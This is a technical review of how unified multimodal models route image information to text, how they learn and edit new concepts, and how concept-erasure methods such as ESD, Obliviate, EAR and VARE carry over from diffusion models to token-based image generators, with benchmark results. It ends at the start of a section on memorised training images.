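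Emu3 fits the pattern less well. Blocking the end-of-image token halved its caption score, but lowered its question-answering score less than blocking the image tokens did. With access to only the end-of-image token, Emu3 scored 0.42 on the questions, little better than VILA-U and Pixtral did with almost no access to the picture. Many of these questions are easy to guess. So the token may give Emu3 the gist of a picture, while detailed answers depend on the image tokens.

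Chameleon-7B has a second, smaller route from image to text. Serra and colleagues write that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role, but blocking the last image token lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, about three quarters of the drop from blocking all the image tokens. In the larger Chameleon, the same block lowered the score by only 0.01.

Activation patching gave the most direct evidence. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal, such as flamingos with great grey owls, and used 100 pictures of each. They ran each model on a picture of one animal, replaced only the end-of-image token's state with one from a picture of the other, and looked at the next word. At the layers where the patch worked best, Chameleon ranked the other animal's name above the original's in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. The patch had no effect in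 LLaVA.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's dependence on a single route from image to text. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 samples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text, and the models learned to get the same information from other tokens. Blocking the end-of-image token then did little harm. The same fine-tuning with the token visible left the dependence in place. A closed system could therefore have started out like Chameleon and lost the dependence in later training, even if its developers never looked for it.

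### Teaching BAGEL an object in one direction

In ordinary training, a unified model sees the same kinds of things in its drawing data and its understanding data, so if it can both draw and name a flamingo, it may have learned each separately. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, avoided this problem by giving made-up names to 56 three-dimensional models of objects, after checking that BAGEL had no consistent response to the names. They rendered each object from 60 viewpoints for training and 20 for testing, then taught BAGEL the name in only one direction, by training it either to draw the object or to caption pictures of it.

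In both cases the original weights stayed frozen and training changed only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. After 480 steps, Qiu and colleagues tested the direction that BAGEL had not practised:

- **Drawing.** BAGEL drew "a photo of a" followed by the name. An image encoder, DINOv2, then looked for the closest match among 24 objects, so chance was 1 in 24, or 0.042.
- **Matching a name.** BAGEL saw the object and chose among four names in the prompt.
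- **Producing a name.** The prompt contained no names. The researchers measured how likely BAGEL was to continue "This is a" with each of eight names, corrected for how likely each name was anyway, and took the highest.

| How BAGEL learned the name | Draws the object (chance 0.042) | Matches the name (chance 0.25) | Produces the name (chance 0.125) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It did not | 0.039 | 0.243 | 0.141 |
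| By drawing | 0.653 | 0.520 | 0.141 |
| By captioning | 0.360 | 0.989 | 0.938 |
| By captioning, with changes only to attention | 0.078 | 0.984 | 0.297 |

The last column covers one group of eight objects, and the others cover all 56. Both kinds of training carried over to the other task. To compare them, Qiu and colleagues divided the gain on the unpractised task by the gain from practising it directly:

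transfer = (A_cross − A_base) / (A_direct − A_base)

This gave 0.36 from drawing to matching names and 0.54 from captioning to drawing, but the uncertainty was too large to say that one direction transfers better.

After learning to draw an object, BAGEL could often pick its made-up name from a list but was no better than before at producing it. When asked an open question, it named none of the eight objects, while the version trained on captions named all eight. This is to be expected because the loss for drawing never includes a word to predict, so nothing in that training makes the name a more likely output.

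*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes a similar finding from other researchers, which it calls "modal aphasia". A model fine-tuned to reproduce something accurately in pictures may still fail to recall it in words. A closed system's ability to draw something is therefore weak evidence that the system can name it, and a multiple-choice test could hide the difference between the two abilities.

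The transfer also depended on which part of BAGEL learned the name. When Qiu and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers of the understanding expert on captions, the drawing score rose to 0.339. When they trained only that expert's attention layers, BAGEL matched names just as well but could hardly draw the objects. It had probably learned to link the name to an image in its input, which doesn't help when the prompt contains only text.

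### Editing a name with the weights frozen

Qiu and colleagues also got BAGEL to draw the objects without training it at all. They showed it eight pictures of an object and averaged the hidden states at the image tokens in one layer. This average, v, is the object's visual address. They then changed the state t at the made-up name in the same layer so that it pointed towards that address:

t′ = t̄ + ‖t − t̄‖ · (v − v̄) / ‖v − v̄‖

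Here t̄ is the average state of the eight names in the group, and v̄ is the average of their visual addresses. The edit keeps the name's distance from the average name and changes only the direction. For example, suppose each state has two numbers, the average name is at (10, 4), and this name is at (13, 8), a distance of 5. If the object's address is higher than the average address in the first number and equal to it in the second, the name moves to (15, 4). The edit subtracts the averages so that it doesn't carry over the gap between text states and image states as groups, which can be large.

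The table shows how often BAGEL drew the right object with the edit at different layers. It also shows the results after Qiu and colleagues trained adapters for 480 steps to align the name's state with the address at that layer, without any training on drawing.

| Layer (numbered 0 to 27) | Edited state, frozen weights | Trained adapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.323 | – |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.602 |
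| 7 | 0.584 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.366 | 0.800 |
| 14 | 0.040 | 0.808 |
| 21 | 0.033 | 0.352 |
| 27 | 0.039 | 0.115 |

At layer 7, the edit recovered about 80% of the gain from training BAGEL to draw the objects. At layer 14, it had no effect, although the name's state pointed at the address just as exactly. The edit may come too late at layer 14 because BAGEL's image positions take information from the prompt in every layer and could already have the object's identity from earlier ones. Training adapters to correct the state at layer 14 can also change earlier layers, which would explain why this method works deeper in the network.

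Braun and colleagues' experiment with inserted words supports the same conclusion, since the window in which insertion worked best in BAGEL ended at almost the same depth. But insertion worked much deeper in Show-o2, so not all hybrids have an early window.

Several controls make it unlikely that the edit worked by accident. When Qiu and colleagues used an edit of the same size to give each name another object's address, the score at layer 3 fell from 0.930 to 0.000 in the group they tested. At layer 24, a quarter-sized edit had no more effect than a full one, so excessive strength doesn't explain why the deep edits failed. A second image encoder, CLIP, gave almost the same curve across layers (correlation 0.997).

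The effect was uneven. At layer 7, BAGEL drew 17 of the 56 objects correctly every time and 6 of them never. The first group, where the researchers had found their effects, scored 0.828 at this layer, well above the average for all seven groups. BAGEL also didn't always draw the exact object. When the only alternative was another object of the same category, the edited version's picture was closer to the right one 69% of the time, against 50% by chance.

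The trained adapters also show that a good alignment score can mislead. Across 36 versions of BAGEL, Qiu and colleagues measured how reliably each name's state pointed to its own object's address instead of another's. Versions with better alignment tended to transfer more (rank correlation 0.68). But when they trained one version to have perfect alignment at the end of the network, its drawing score fell from 0.562 to 0.492, although the correlation alone would have suggested a large improvement.

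Aligning the states at layer 14 also did less damage than training the model to draw new objects in the usual way. After 960 steps of ordinary training on eight objects, BAGEL's score on GenEval prompts fell from 0.681 to 0.401, mostly because it became worse at drawing two objects together and positioning them. Alignment taught it the objects about equally well and left the score at 0.680. Training on drawing can't be the whole cause of the drop, although Qiu and colleagues attribute it to that, because 640 steps of training on drawing and captioning together gave a score of 0.692.

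### The same edit in other models

Qiu and colleagues repeated the frozen-weight edit on three more models, using 12 objects. Janus-Pro-1B generates its tokens in reading order, while Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion use discrete diffusion.

| Model | How it reads pictures | Unedited | Best layer, visual address | State of a real word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | Semantic encoder | 0.036 | 0.584 | – |
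| Janus-Pro-1B | Semantic encoder | 0.052 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Lumina-DiMOO-8B | Reconstruction codebook | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.656 |
| Omni-Diffusion-7B | Reconstruction codebook | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Janus-Pro behaved much like BAGEL. The edit worked best at layer 2 of 24 and had almost no effect by halfway through the network. Giving each name the wrong address also removed the effect. The result therefore transferred between a hybrid and a discrete-token model that also differ in size and in the language model they started from.

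In the other two models, the visual address, which is made from pictures, had no clear effect at any layer. The method itself still worked, as the last column shows. Replacing the address with the state of a real word, such as "elephant", made both models draw that thing far more often.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that, at the layer where the name enters, a model must represent objects in the same semantic format for drawing and for understanding. If so, states built from a reconstruction codebook may never align with a word's meaning.

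Four models are too few to establish that the codebook causes the failures, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The two that failed are the only ones that use discrete diffusion, so the way they generate images could be the cause instead. The test with real words rules out the possibility that these models ignore edited names, but not that their image states took a different form because of how they learned to generate images. Testing Emu3 would separate the two explanations, because it combines a reconstruction codebook with ordinary next-token prediction.

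Qiu and colleagues may also have chosen the wrong location. They averaged over the image tokens, which lose category information after the early layers in Chameleon and Emu3. If Lumina-DiMOO also gathers the content of a picture somewhere else, the average would miss it. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with the larger Chameleon. Removing the direction between its image and text states seemed to have no clear effect when they calculated that direction from random token numbers. It did have an effect when they used full sequences with images encoded by Chameleon's own tokenizer, which gave a quite different direction.

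### Shared weights

One might expect more transfer between drawing and understanding in a model that uses more of the same weights for both. Qiu and colleagues measured this overlap in BAGEL and Janus-Pro by dividing the number of parameters that both tasks use by the number that at least one uses. The ratio is 0.500 in BAGEL, where understanding uses one expert and drawing uses both, and 0.873 in Janus-Pro.

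BAGEL transferred more than Janus-Pro even though it shares fewer weights. On the same 12-object test, its transfer was 0.539 from drawing to understanding and 0.924 from understanding to drawing, compared with 0.291 and 0.473 for Janus-Pro. BAGEL is also about nine times as large, so this doesn't show that sharing fewer weights helps, but it does show that the share of common weights can't be used to rank models by how well their two abilities connect.

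In BAGEL, the shared weights affected how much training on captions carried over to drawing. Qiu and colleagues kept the total adapter size fixed but moved some of the adapter weights from the understanding expert, which both tasks use, to the generation expert. After training on captions, BAGEL still matched every name, but its drawing score fell from 0.531 to 0.242 as the shared part shrank to a quarter. There was no transfer when all the adapter weights were in the generation expert.

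*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that training a model on understanding and drawing together improved understanding and harmed drawing when both tasks used the same weights. The effects were reversed in a model with separate experts, like BAGEL. Knowing that a closed system is better at one task than the other would therefore tell us little about how its weights are arranged, unless we also knew how well it would have done if trained on each task alone.

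### Training from scratch or the type of encoder

Serra and colleagues mainly divide the models into those trained from scratch on text and images and those built on an existing language model. Qiu and colleagues divide them into those that use semantic encoders and those that use reconstruction codebooks. The two divisions group most of the models the same way.

| Model | Starting point | How it reads pictures | Route from picture to text | Visual address in the name |
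| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon | From scratch | Reconstruction codebook | Mainly one token | No test |
| Emu3 | From scratch | Reconstruction codebook | Partly one token | No test |
| Janus and Janus-Pro | Language model | Semantic encoder | Many tokens (Janus) | Works (Janus-Pro) |
| BAGEL | Language model | Semantic encoder | No test | Works |
| LLaVA | Language model | Semantic encoder | Many tokens | Cannot draw |
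| VILA-U | Language model | Codebook of semantic features | Many tokens | No test |
| Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion | Language model | Reconstruction codebook | No test | No effect |

VILA-U doesn't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same result for it. It started from a language model, and its codebook encodes features from SigLIP, which also puts it on the semantic side of Qiu and colleagues' distinction. It does show that turning pictures into discrete tokens is not enough to create a single route, since its text uses many image tokens.

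The accounts lead to different predictions for Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion. Both models started from language models, like Janus, but read pictures through reconstruction codebooks, like Chameleon. If only the starting point mattered, they should have behaved like Janus in Qiu and colleagues' test, but they did not. However, that test concerns the route from a picture to a drawing by way of a name, and nobody has run the knockout experiment on these models. The two studies may be measuring effects with different causes.

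Serra and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce images as well as text, training it from scratch, and encoding pictures with a reconstruction codebook all contribute to the single route. Janus and VILA-U show that producing images is not enough by itself. No model in the study starts from a trained language model and uses a reconstruction codebook, so the results can't separate the effect of the codebook from that of training from scratch.

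Liquid would be a good model for this because it starts from a language model but has no separate encoder for reading images. If blocking its end-of-image token ruined its captions, the codebook would be the more likely cause, whereas if blocking the token made no difference, the more likely cause would be starting from a language model.

There is also some evidence that encoder type matters less than Qiu and colleagues suggest. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) traced how training on language, image understanding and image generation affect one another. It reports the same trends for models that work on raw pixels, which are no more semantic than a reconstruction codebook, as for models with other encoders. But these models learned the tasks together over a long training run, which may give a network time to build a common format that a single edit can't create.

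If Qiu and colleagues are right, a visual address averaged over image tokens should not help Chameleon or Emu3 draw a new object, while the state of a real word should. Researchers could test this now, though for Chameleon they would have to use Anole, the version that can draw. It would also be worth trying an address taken from the end-of-image token, where both models gather the category of a picture. If that worked, the problem would be where the averaged address was taken from, not the codebook.

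Under these accounts, predictions for a closed system depend on its training and its image encoder. If it was trained on text and images from the start and encodes images with a reconstruction codebook, its text probably depends heavily on one or a few tokens after each image. If it was built from a language model and uses a semantic encoder, the image information is probably spread across more tokens, and the system should be able to draw a new object it learned from captions. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o was built from a language model or what kind of image encoder it uses. xAI describes Aurora in terms closer to Chameleon, but doesn't mention an encoder either.

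A company that wanted both abilities in one network would still have several ways to get them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) looks for directions in the hidden states that influence both image and text output, mainly in the model UniAR. It reports difficulty finding an open model that was unified enough and also generated good images. The best closed systems generate very good images, so the open models closest to them in internal design may be poor matches in ability.

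### End-of-text tokens and padding in diffusion models

Stable Diffusion has no route from image to text, so nothing in it corresponds directly to Chameleon's end-of-image token. The nearest parallel is the end-of-text token in its text encoder, CLIP. A prompt may influence the picture through the vectors for its words or through this token.

*ReFACT* (2023) explains that CLIP's end-of-text token is the only one that can collect information from the whole prompt, because each token in the text encoder can use only the tokens before it. It is also the token that CLIP's developers compared with images in training. Chameleon's end-of-image token similarly comes at the end of its image, but it was not directly trained to summarise anything.

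Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, ran an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that resembles Serra and colleagues' patching. They swapped the end-of-text vectors within 3,000 pairs of prompts, leaving the word vectors in place. The pictures usually matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors. For example, with the word vectors of "a brown chair" and the end-of-text vectors of "a blue bird", Stable Diffusion drew a bird, though some brown still appeared in the picture.

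This swap replaced many vectors, because Stable Diffusion pads the unused part of a prompt with copies of the end-of-text token. A three-word prompt has more than 70 of them. But *STEDiff* (2026) reports that a single end-of-text token is enough to produce a similar image, so the number of copies doesn't fully explain the result.

As in Chameleon, attention alone would have pointed to the wrong token. Yi and colleagues found that the token at the start of the prompt received more than 90% of the attention, although it comes before every word and so can't contain any of the prompt. The end-of-text token is a strong route, but not the only one. The words still matter, as the brown bird shows, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) stresses that Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of vectors rather than a single one.

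Whether a spare token carries information depends on the model's training. *Padding Tone* (2025) shows this for padding, the filler that brings a prompt up to a fixed length. The study covered six models and 500 prompts, with ten images for each prompt and setting. To find out what the padding contributed, the researchers replaced the word vectors with "clean" padding from an empty prompt and kept the padding the encoder had processed with the real prompt. Then they kept the word vectors and replaced the processed padding with clean padding.

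- In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, which use frozen text encoders, the padding made almost no difference.
- In Rombach and colleagues' original latent diffusion model and in LLaMA-UNet, where the text encoder had learned together with the image generator, the padding contained much of the prompt. LLaMA-UNet's pictures matched the prompt better from the padding alone than from the words alone.
- In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the padding was empty when it left the text encoder but picked up information during denoising.

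For FLUX.1, the researchers repeated the replacement before every attention block at every step. Pictures made from the words alone matched the prompt as well as normal ones did, with a CLIP score of 0.33. Pictures made from the padding alone scored 0.22, compared with 0.10 for an empty prompt. Joint attention makes it possible for the padding to contribute to the picture. The padding mainly supplied visual qualities, such as the cosy look of a living room, while the words supplied the objects.

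LLaMA-UNet is the most relevant of these to a generator built into a language model, since its text encoder is a language model adapted for image generation. Information about the prompt was mostly in the padding closest to it. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30 on its own, the second 0.23, and the third 0.17. When the researchers weakened the adaptation, fewer padding tokens carried this information. The language model had learned to store the prompt in the positions just after it because that helped the image generator.

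Something similar could happen when Chameleon, Emu3 or a closed token model generates an image. A few tokens, such as the marker that opens the image, come between the prompt and the first image token, and each can collect information from the whole prompt. Serra and colleagues didn't test this direction. Qiu and colleagues' experiment on BAGEL doesn't answer the question either, because an edit to the name could affect the image directly or through a later token. In Emu3, a researcher could block attention from the image tokens to the words of the prompt, leaving only the tokens in between. If Emu3 still drew three oranges in a blue bowl, it would have a single route for generating images too.

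## Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it stops drawing one thing, such as a logo or an artist's style, but still draws everything else. Developers want to erase concepts to prevent harmful or infringing pictures. Erasure also tests whether methods transfer from one kind of generator to another, because an erasure method has to fit the way the generator makes its pictures. Researchers have applied methods that work on Stable Diffusion to token models. When these methods failed, fixing them helped researchers identify which parts had depended on diffusion.

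### Guidance in reverse

ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion) is a standard method for erasing concepts from diffusion models. It reverses classifier-free guidance, training the model to move away from the unwanted concept when the prompt names it.

It uses two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student that learns. As Shakibania and colleagues present it, the teacher makes two predictions for the same noisy latent zₜ, one with the concept's name c as the prompt and one with the empty prompt ∅. The student's target is

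ε_target = ε*(zₜ, ∅) − η·[ε*(zₜ, c) − ε*(zₜ, ∅)]

where ε* is the teacher's noise prediction and η sets the strength. The student receives the concept's name, and training lowers the squared error between its own prediction and this target. This is the ordinary guidance formula with a scale of −η. Each training step uses a single, randomly chosen noise level.

For a token model, the obvious translation replaces the noise predictions with logits. The earlier invented example of a bowl of oranges shows what happens to the scores if "oranges" is the concept to erase and η is 2:

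| Codebook entry | Logit without prompt | Logit with prompt | Target logit | Probability with prompt | Target probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More background | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 69% | 73% |
| Orange peel | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 25% | 0.3% |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% | 27% |

Orange peel almost disappears, as intended. But grass becomes more likely than it was with no prompt (11%), because the formula also promotes whatever the prompt had made less likely. A large η can therefore distort parts of the picture unrelated to the concept.

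### Why the direct translation fails

In a diffusion model, the teacher's predictions with and without the prompt are made from the same noisy latent. In a token model, each prediction also depends on the image tokens generated so far. If the teacher generates one image with the prompt and another without it, the two soon differ. By the middle of the sequence, one might contain half a drinks can while the other contains half a field. The difference between their logits then mostly reflects the different images rather than the effect of the prompt.

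Shakibania and colleagues tried to erase the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid. When the two predictions used separate pictures, training ruined Liquid's images well before the logo disappeared. When both predictions followed the same tokens, training no longer ruined the images, but updating one token at a time had erased nothing after 40 training steps. Updating every token in the picture at once erased the logo within 20 steps.

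Token models can avoid this mismatch. Ordinary guidance in LlamaGen or Emu3 already makes both predictions from the same earlier tokens. Guidance itself still made sense, but the direct translation failed because it left out this shared context, which diffusion supplies automatically.

Single-step updates suit token models less well than diffusion models. One step of ESD gives the student an error signal for every position in the latent, while one token update covers only one of Liquid's 1,024 patches. Single-step updates are not ideal even in diffusion. Shakibania and colleagues cite EraseFlow, a diffusion method that erased concepts more effectively by training on whole generation runs.

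In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already tried ESD on Janus-Pro, using randomly chosen patches. They report that parts of the pictures collapsed, and that erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts containing "naked". Their evidence is a few example pictures, with no measurements. They offer three explanations: Janus-Pro has no cross-attention, it generates images patch by patch, and its language model separates related words so well that erasing one leaves the others intact.

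The last explanation looks doubtful for Janus-Pro. Shakibania and colleagues later erased nudity from it using only the word "nudity", and the detection rate, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 37.7% to 8.2%. Using a longer description lowered the rate only slightly further, to 6.3%. The way ESD's updates were translated was therefore probably a bigger problem than the choice of word. The wording mattered much more for Emu3-Gen, where the detection rate was 27.8% after erasure with the single word and 4.8% after erasure with the longer description.

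### Obliviate's three changes

Shakibania and colleagues' method, Obliviate, keeps ESD's reversed guidance and changes the training around it. The teacher first generates a complete picture x̂ of the unwanted concept. It then makes both predictions at every position k from that picture's earlier tokens:

z_target⁽ᵏ⁾ = z*(x̂₍<k₎, ∅) − η·[z*(x̂₍<k₎, c) − z*(x̂₍<k₎, ∅)]

Here z* denotes the teacher's logits. The first change is to share the tokens. This also helps locate the concept, because the two predictions should differ most where the model depends on the prompt to continue generating the concept.

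The second change is to train on all N positions of the picture together. This adds little compute in a token model, because the causal mask lets the network predict every position in one pass. A diffusion model would need a separate pass for each noise level.

The third change concerns the loss. The direct translation picks one token from the target distribution and trains the student to predict it. But many codebook entries look nearly alike, and an update that favours one of them penalises others that would have done just as well. Obliviate instead compares the whole target distribution p with the student's distribution q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

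D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v)·log[p(v)/q(v)]

summed over all codebook entries v and averaged over positions. This is arguably a closer translation of ESD than the single-token version. For two normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so ESD's squared error already compares distributions in this sense.

On Liquid, the new KL loss mainly helped preserve image quality. After nudity erasure, FID was 15.4 with the KL loss and 23.2 with single-token targets, compared with 14.2 for the original model. The KL loss also erased nudity better on three of four benchmarks, but the differences were small.

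### Results on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic detector found the concept, before and after erasure. Ring-A-Bell tests whether erasure still works under difficult prompts, and T2I-RiskyPrompt is a more general safety benchmark.

| Model | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | Gore | Coca-Cola logo | FID, original | FID after erasing nudity |
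| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid | 91.58 → 3.15 | 45.82 → 3.73 | 87.65 → 39.06 | 94.60 → 5.22 | 14.24 | 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | 82.10 → 11.57 | 45.91 → 4.97 | 86.94 → 56.78 | 98.74 → 4.14 | 12.14 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | 55.79 → 1.05 | 62.08 → 18.11 | 94.74 → 77.83 | 87.77 → 0.18 | 12.39 | 12.31 |

The fall from 91.58% to 3.15% is large. But the percentages are consistent with a set of about 95 pictures, in which the count would have fallen from 87 to 3, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

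Gore was much harder to erase. Part of the remainder may come from the detector, which flags other inappropriate content as well as blood.

Quality fell most in Emu3-Gen, where raising η from 1 to 2 increased FID from 15.3 to 25.6. Janus-Pro's FID did not worsen at an η of 10. The same principle worked in all three token models, but a good setting for one would have been useless or harmful in another.

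It is less clear whether Obliviate removes a model's ability to draw something or only the link between the thing and its name. Erasing the logo using the brand's name worked far better than using a description of the logo, which left Emu3-Gen's detection rate at 91.2%. The test prompts also named the brand, so the low rates in the table don't establish that the models could no longer draw the logo.

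A token model also uses its transformer to interpret pictures, so erasing a concept could damage that ability too. Erasure apparently did not do so in Janus-Pro. Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five ImageNet categories and retested the model on POPE, which checks whether a model correctly reports the objects in a picture. It scored about 87.5, compared with 87.8 before erasure. Its score on GenEval, which tests image generation, fell from 79.4 to about 74 or 75, so the damage was to generation. However, POPE is a general test and does not measure whether the model could still recognise the erased categories.

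Erasing several concepts together worked less well. The detector found none of the erased categories when there were one or two, but its average detection rate was 47.6% when there were five. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where its method, CeFlune, was notably less effective at erasing five concepts together than one at a time. The researchers behind Obliviate trained a separate adapter for each category and then merged them, which may also have contributed to its drop in effectiveness.

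### Safety guidance that changes over time

Guidance can also suppress a concept without changing the weights. Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted concept, so guidance steers generation away from it. On Liquid, this lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 91.58% to 35.79%, a much weaker effect than Obliviate's.

Safe Latent Diffusion, another method for diffusion models, has two features that depend more clearly on revising the whole picture. It waits for the first few denoising steps before applying its safety guidance, so that the layout can form undisturbed. It also has a momentum term, which carries safety guidance from earlier steps over to later ones at the same place in the latent. Neither feature makes sense in a token model, because waiting would leave the top of the picture unguided, and momentum needs repeated updates to the same patch, which a token model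 doesn't make.

Shakibania and colleagues removed both parts and then searched more than 100 combinations of settings. The strength that worked was 3, whereas the recommended range for the diffusion version is 100 to 3,000. The results were still uneven. On Janus-Pro, detections fell from 55.8% to 22.1% on Ring-A-Bell but rose from 14.4% to 20.3% on I2P, a benchmark of prompts from real users.

### EAR

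EAR also adapts ESD but uses different fixes to make it work. It divides the image's tokens into separate windows and adds up the errors within each window before updating the weights. It skips any window whose total error falls below a threshold, on the assumption that the window has little to do with the concept. Instead of the empty prompt, it uses a matching prompt with the concept replaced.

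| Concept erased from Janus-Pro | Detected before | Detected after | FID before | FID after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 58% | 25% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

In Fan and colleagues' own tests, the best window was 100 tokens long for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh. They also found that training the first five layers worked best. Training four erased too little, and training eight or ten harmed unrelated pictures. This fits the finding that BAGEL and a smaller Janus-Pro respond to edits of a name only in their early layers, although Fan and colleagues did not try training later layers alone.

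Shakibania and colleagues retested EAR on their own benchmarks. It did well on nudity, with 11.6% on Ring-A-Bell, but raised FID from 12.4 to 31.6. For the logo, it lowered detections only from 87.8% to 85.6%. Shakibania's team used Fan and colleagues' released model for nudity but had to train the logo version themselves with the published code, so a poorly chosen window could explain some of the failure on the logo. The damage to quality is more certain, because both teams measured a large increase in FID after nudity erasure.

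### Erasure in a next-scale model

Infinity gives an independent check on the importance of shared tokens. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, first translated diffusion erasure by replacing noise predictions at each timestep with token predictions at each scale. Errors in the coarse grids carried over to the finer ones, and the pictures collapsed. Their framework, VARE, prevents this by giving the teacher and the student the same coarser grids, r₍<i₎, before each prediction:

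‖p_θ(rᵢ | r₍<i₎, concept prompt) − p*(rᵢ | r₍<i₎, neutral prompt)‖²

The grids come from the neutral prompt, which might ask for a small wooden cabin instead of a small wooden church. Grids from the concept's own prompt helped less, although Obliviate uses tokens from that kind of picture. The difference probably comes from the targets. Obliviate pushes away from the concept, so it needs a picture in which the concept appears. VARE copies what the teacher would do with a neutral prompt, which is harder if the earlier grids already contain a church.

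Zhong and colleagues then ran several diffusion methods inside this framework, along with their own version, S-VARE. The table shows the results for erasing churches from Infinity. ESD-x and ESD-u are versions of ESD that train different parts of the network.

| Method | Churches recognised | Other objects recognised | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 76.0% | 31.1 |
| UCE | 92.8% | 71.2% | 33.7 |
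| ESD-x | 3.8% | 58.1% | 34.9 |
| ESD-u | 4.2% | 50.3% | 34.4 |
| S-VARE | 4.4% | 75.7% | 31.5 |

With shared grids, ESD erased churches as thoroughly as S-VARE but damaged other objects much more. Reversed guidance therefore works in both reading-order and next-scale models if the predictions start from the same partial picture.

UCE's failure is more surprising because Infinity has the cross-attention that UCE edits. Without any training, UCE calculates new key and value matrices that map the concept's word vectors to the same outputs as neutral ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Infinity's text encoder, T5, and its image transformer are robust to such changes. Trying UCE on DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model that also combines T5 with cross-attention, would help separate the effect of the text encoder from that of next-scale generation. Until then, cross-attention like Stable Diffusion's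 is not enough reason to expect an edit to work on another model.

Another method trains the network to predict random noise when the prompt contains the concept. This suits diffusion models, which normally predict noise, but it destroyed Infinity's ability to generate pictures from text. Zhong and colleagues had to replace the noise with tokens from the neutral prompt.

The loss that worked for erasure differed even between token models. S-VARE uses cross-entropy to erase and KL divergence to preserve other content, and swapping them made Infinity produce coloured blocks. Obliviate erases better with KL. However, Infinity predicts each token as a set of separate bits rather than as one entry from a list, and S-VARE ignores tokens in which few bits are wrong. The S-VARE experiment also changed both losses at once, so it is unclear which change caused the blocks.

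In a test of nudity erasure, S-VARE reduced detections of sensitive body parts from 158 to 5, but it also reduced detections of ordinary ones, such as feet, from 112 to 57.

### Methods that use other shared parts

Some methods avoid the differences in how models generate images by working on a component the models share. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a similar dictionary of features. The transcoder then replaces that layer, and the researcher switches off the features for the unwanted concept. The paper applies this to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, so the general approach can work for both diffusion and next-scale generation, although each model needs its own transcoder.

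Other methods apply only to token-based models. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses a "safe codebook" to suppress harmful pictures and reports success on Janus-Pro, VILA-U, Emu3, LlamaGen and OmniMamba. This method has no direct equivalent for Stable Diffusion, which has no codebook to modify, or for any closed generator that produces continuous latents.

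### Predictions for hybrids

There appears to be no published attempt to erase a concept from BAGEL or another hybrid. The closest evidence comes from diffusion models that use flow matching. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, describe how existing methods for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 train a student to match a guided teacher's velocities. For BAGEL, the same target would be

v_target = v*(zₜ, ∅) − η·[v*(zₜ, c) − v*(zₜ, ∅)]

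BAGEL's guidance already uses both predictions, and they start from the same noisy latent, so the mismatch that ruined Liquid's images should not arise. Training at one noise level at a time should also work, though less well than training on whole runs.

The loss may still need adjusting because, as with tokens, the measure of distance affects what the model loses along with the concept. Leghettas and Püschel replace squared error with a learned Bregman divergence, from a family that includes squared error and KL divergence. Their method cut the rate of unsafe pictures for gore from 53.9% to 14.4%, but for some concepts it preserved other content less well.

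Because BAGEL has two experts, training only the generation expert to erase a concept should stop the model from drawing it but leave it able to recognise the concept and write about it. Qiu and colleagues' experiments support this, since nothing BAGEL learned from captions carried over to drawing when all the new weights were in the generation expert. HunyuanImage-3.0 lacks this separation because its text and images share attention weights.

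Planning could weaken the edit, because the description BAGEL writes before drawing might leave out the name the training targeted. The Coca-Cola results suggest that a name and a description of the same thing can have quite different effects, so tests of BAGEL after the erasure should be run with planning both on and off.

The makers of closed generators could probably use reversed guidance with any of these designs, as long as the model can predict with and without the prompt. An outsider can't tell whether they have. If a closed generator never draws a certain logo, the company may have erased it, but filters, prompt rewriting or gaps in the training data could have the same effect.

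## Memorised training images

A generator learns a logo or an artist's style from many pictures, but it can also reproduce a single training picture almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. They first documented it in diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and have since found it in open autoregressive models. Tests for memorisation work far better on autoregressive models, because these give a probability for every token, so it is hard to establish whether they also memorise more.

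### Near-copies from Stable Diffusion

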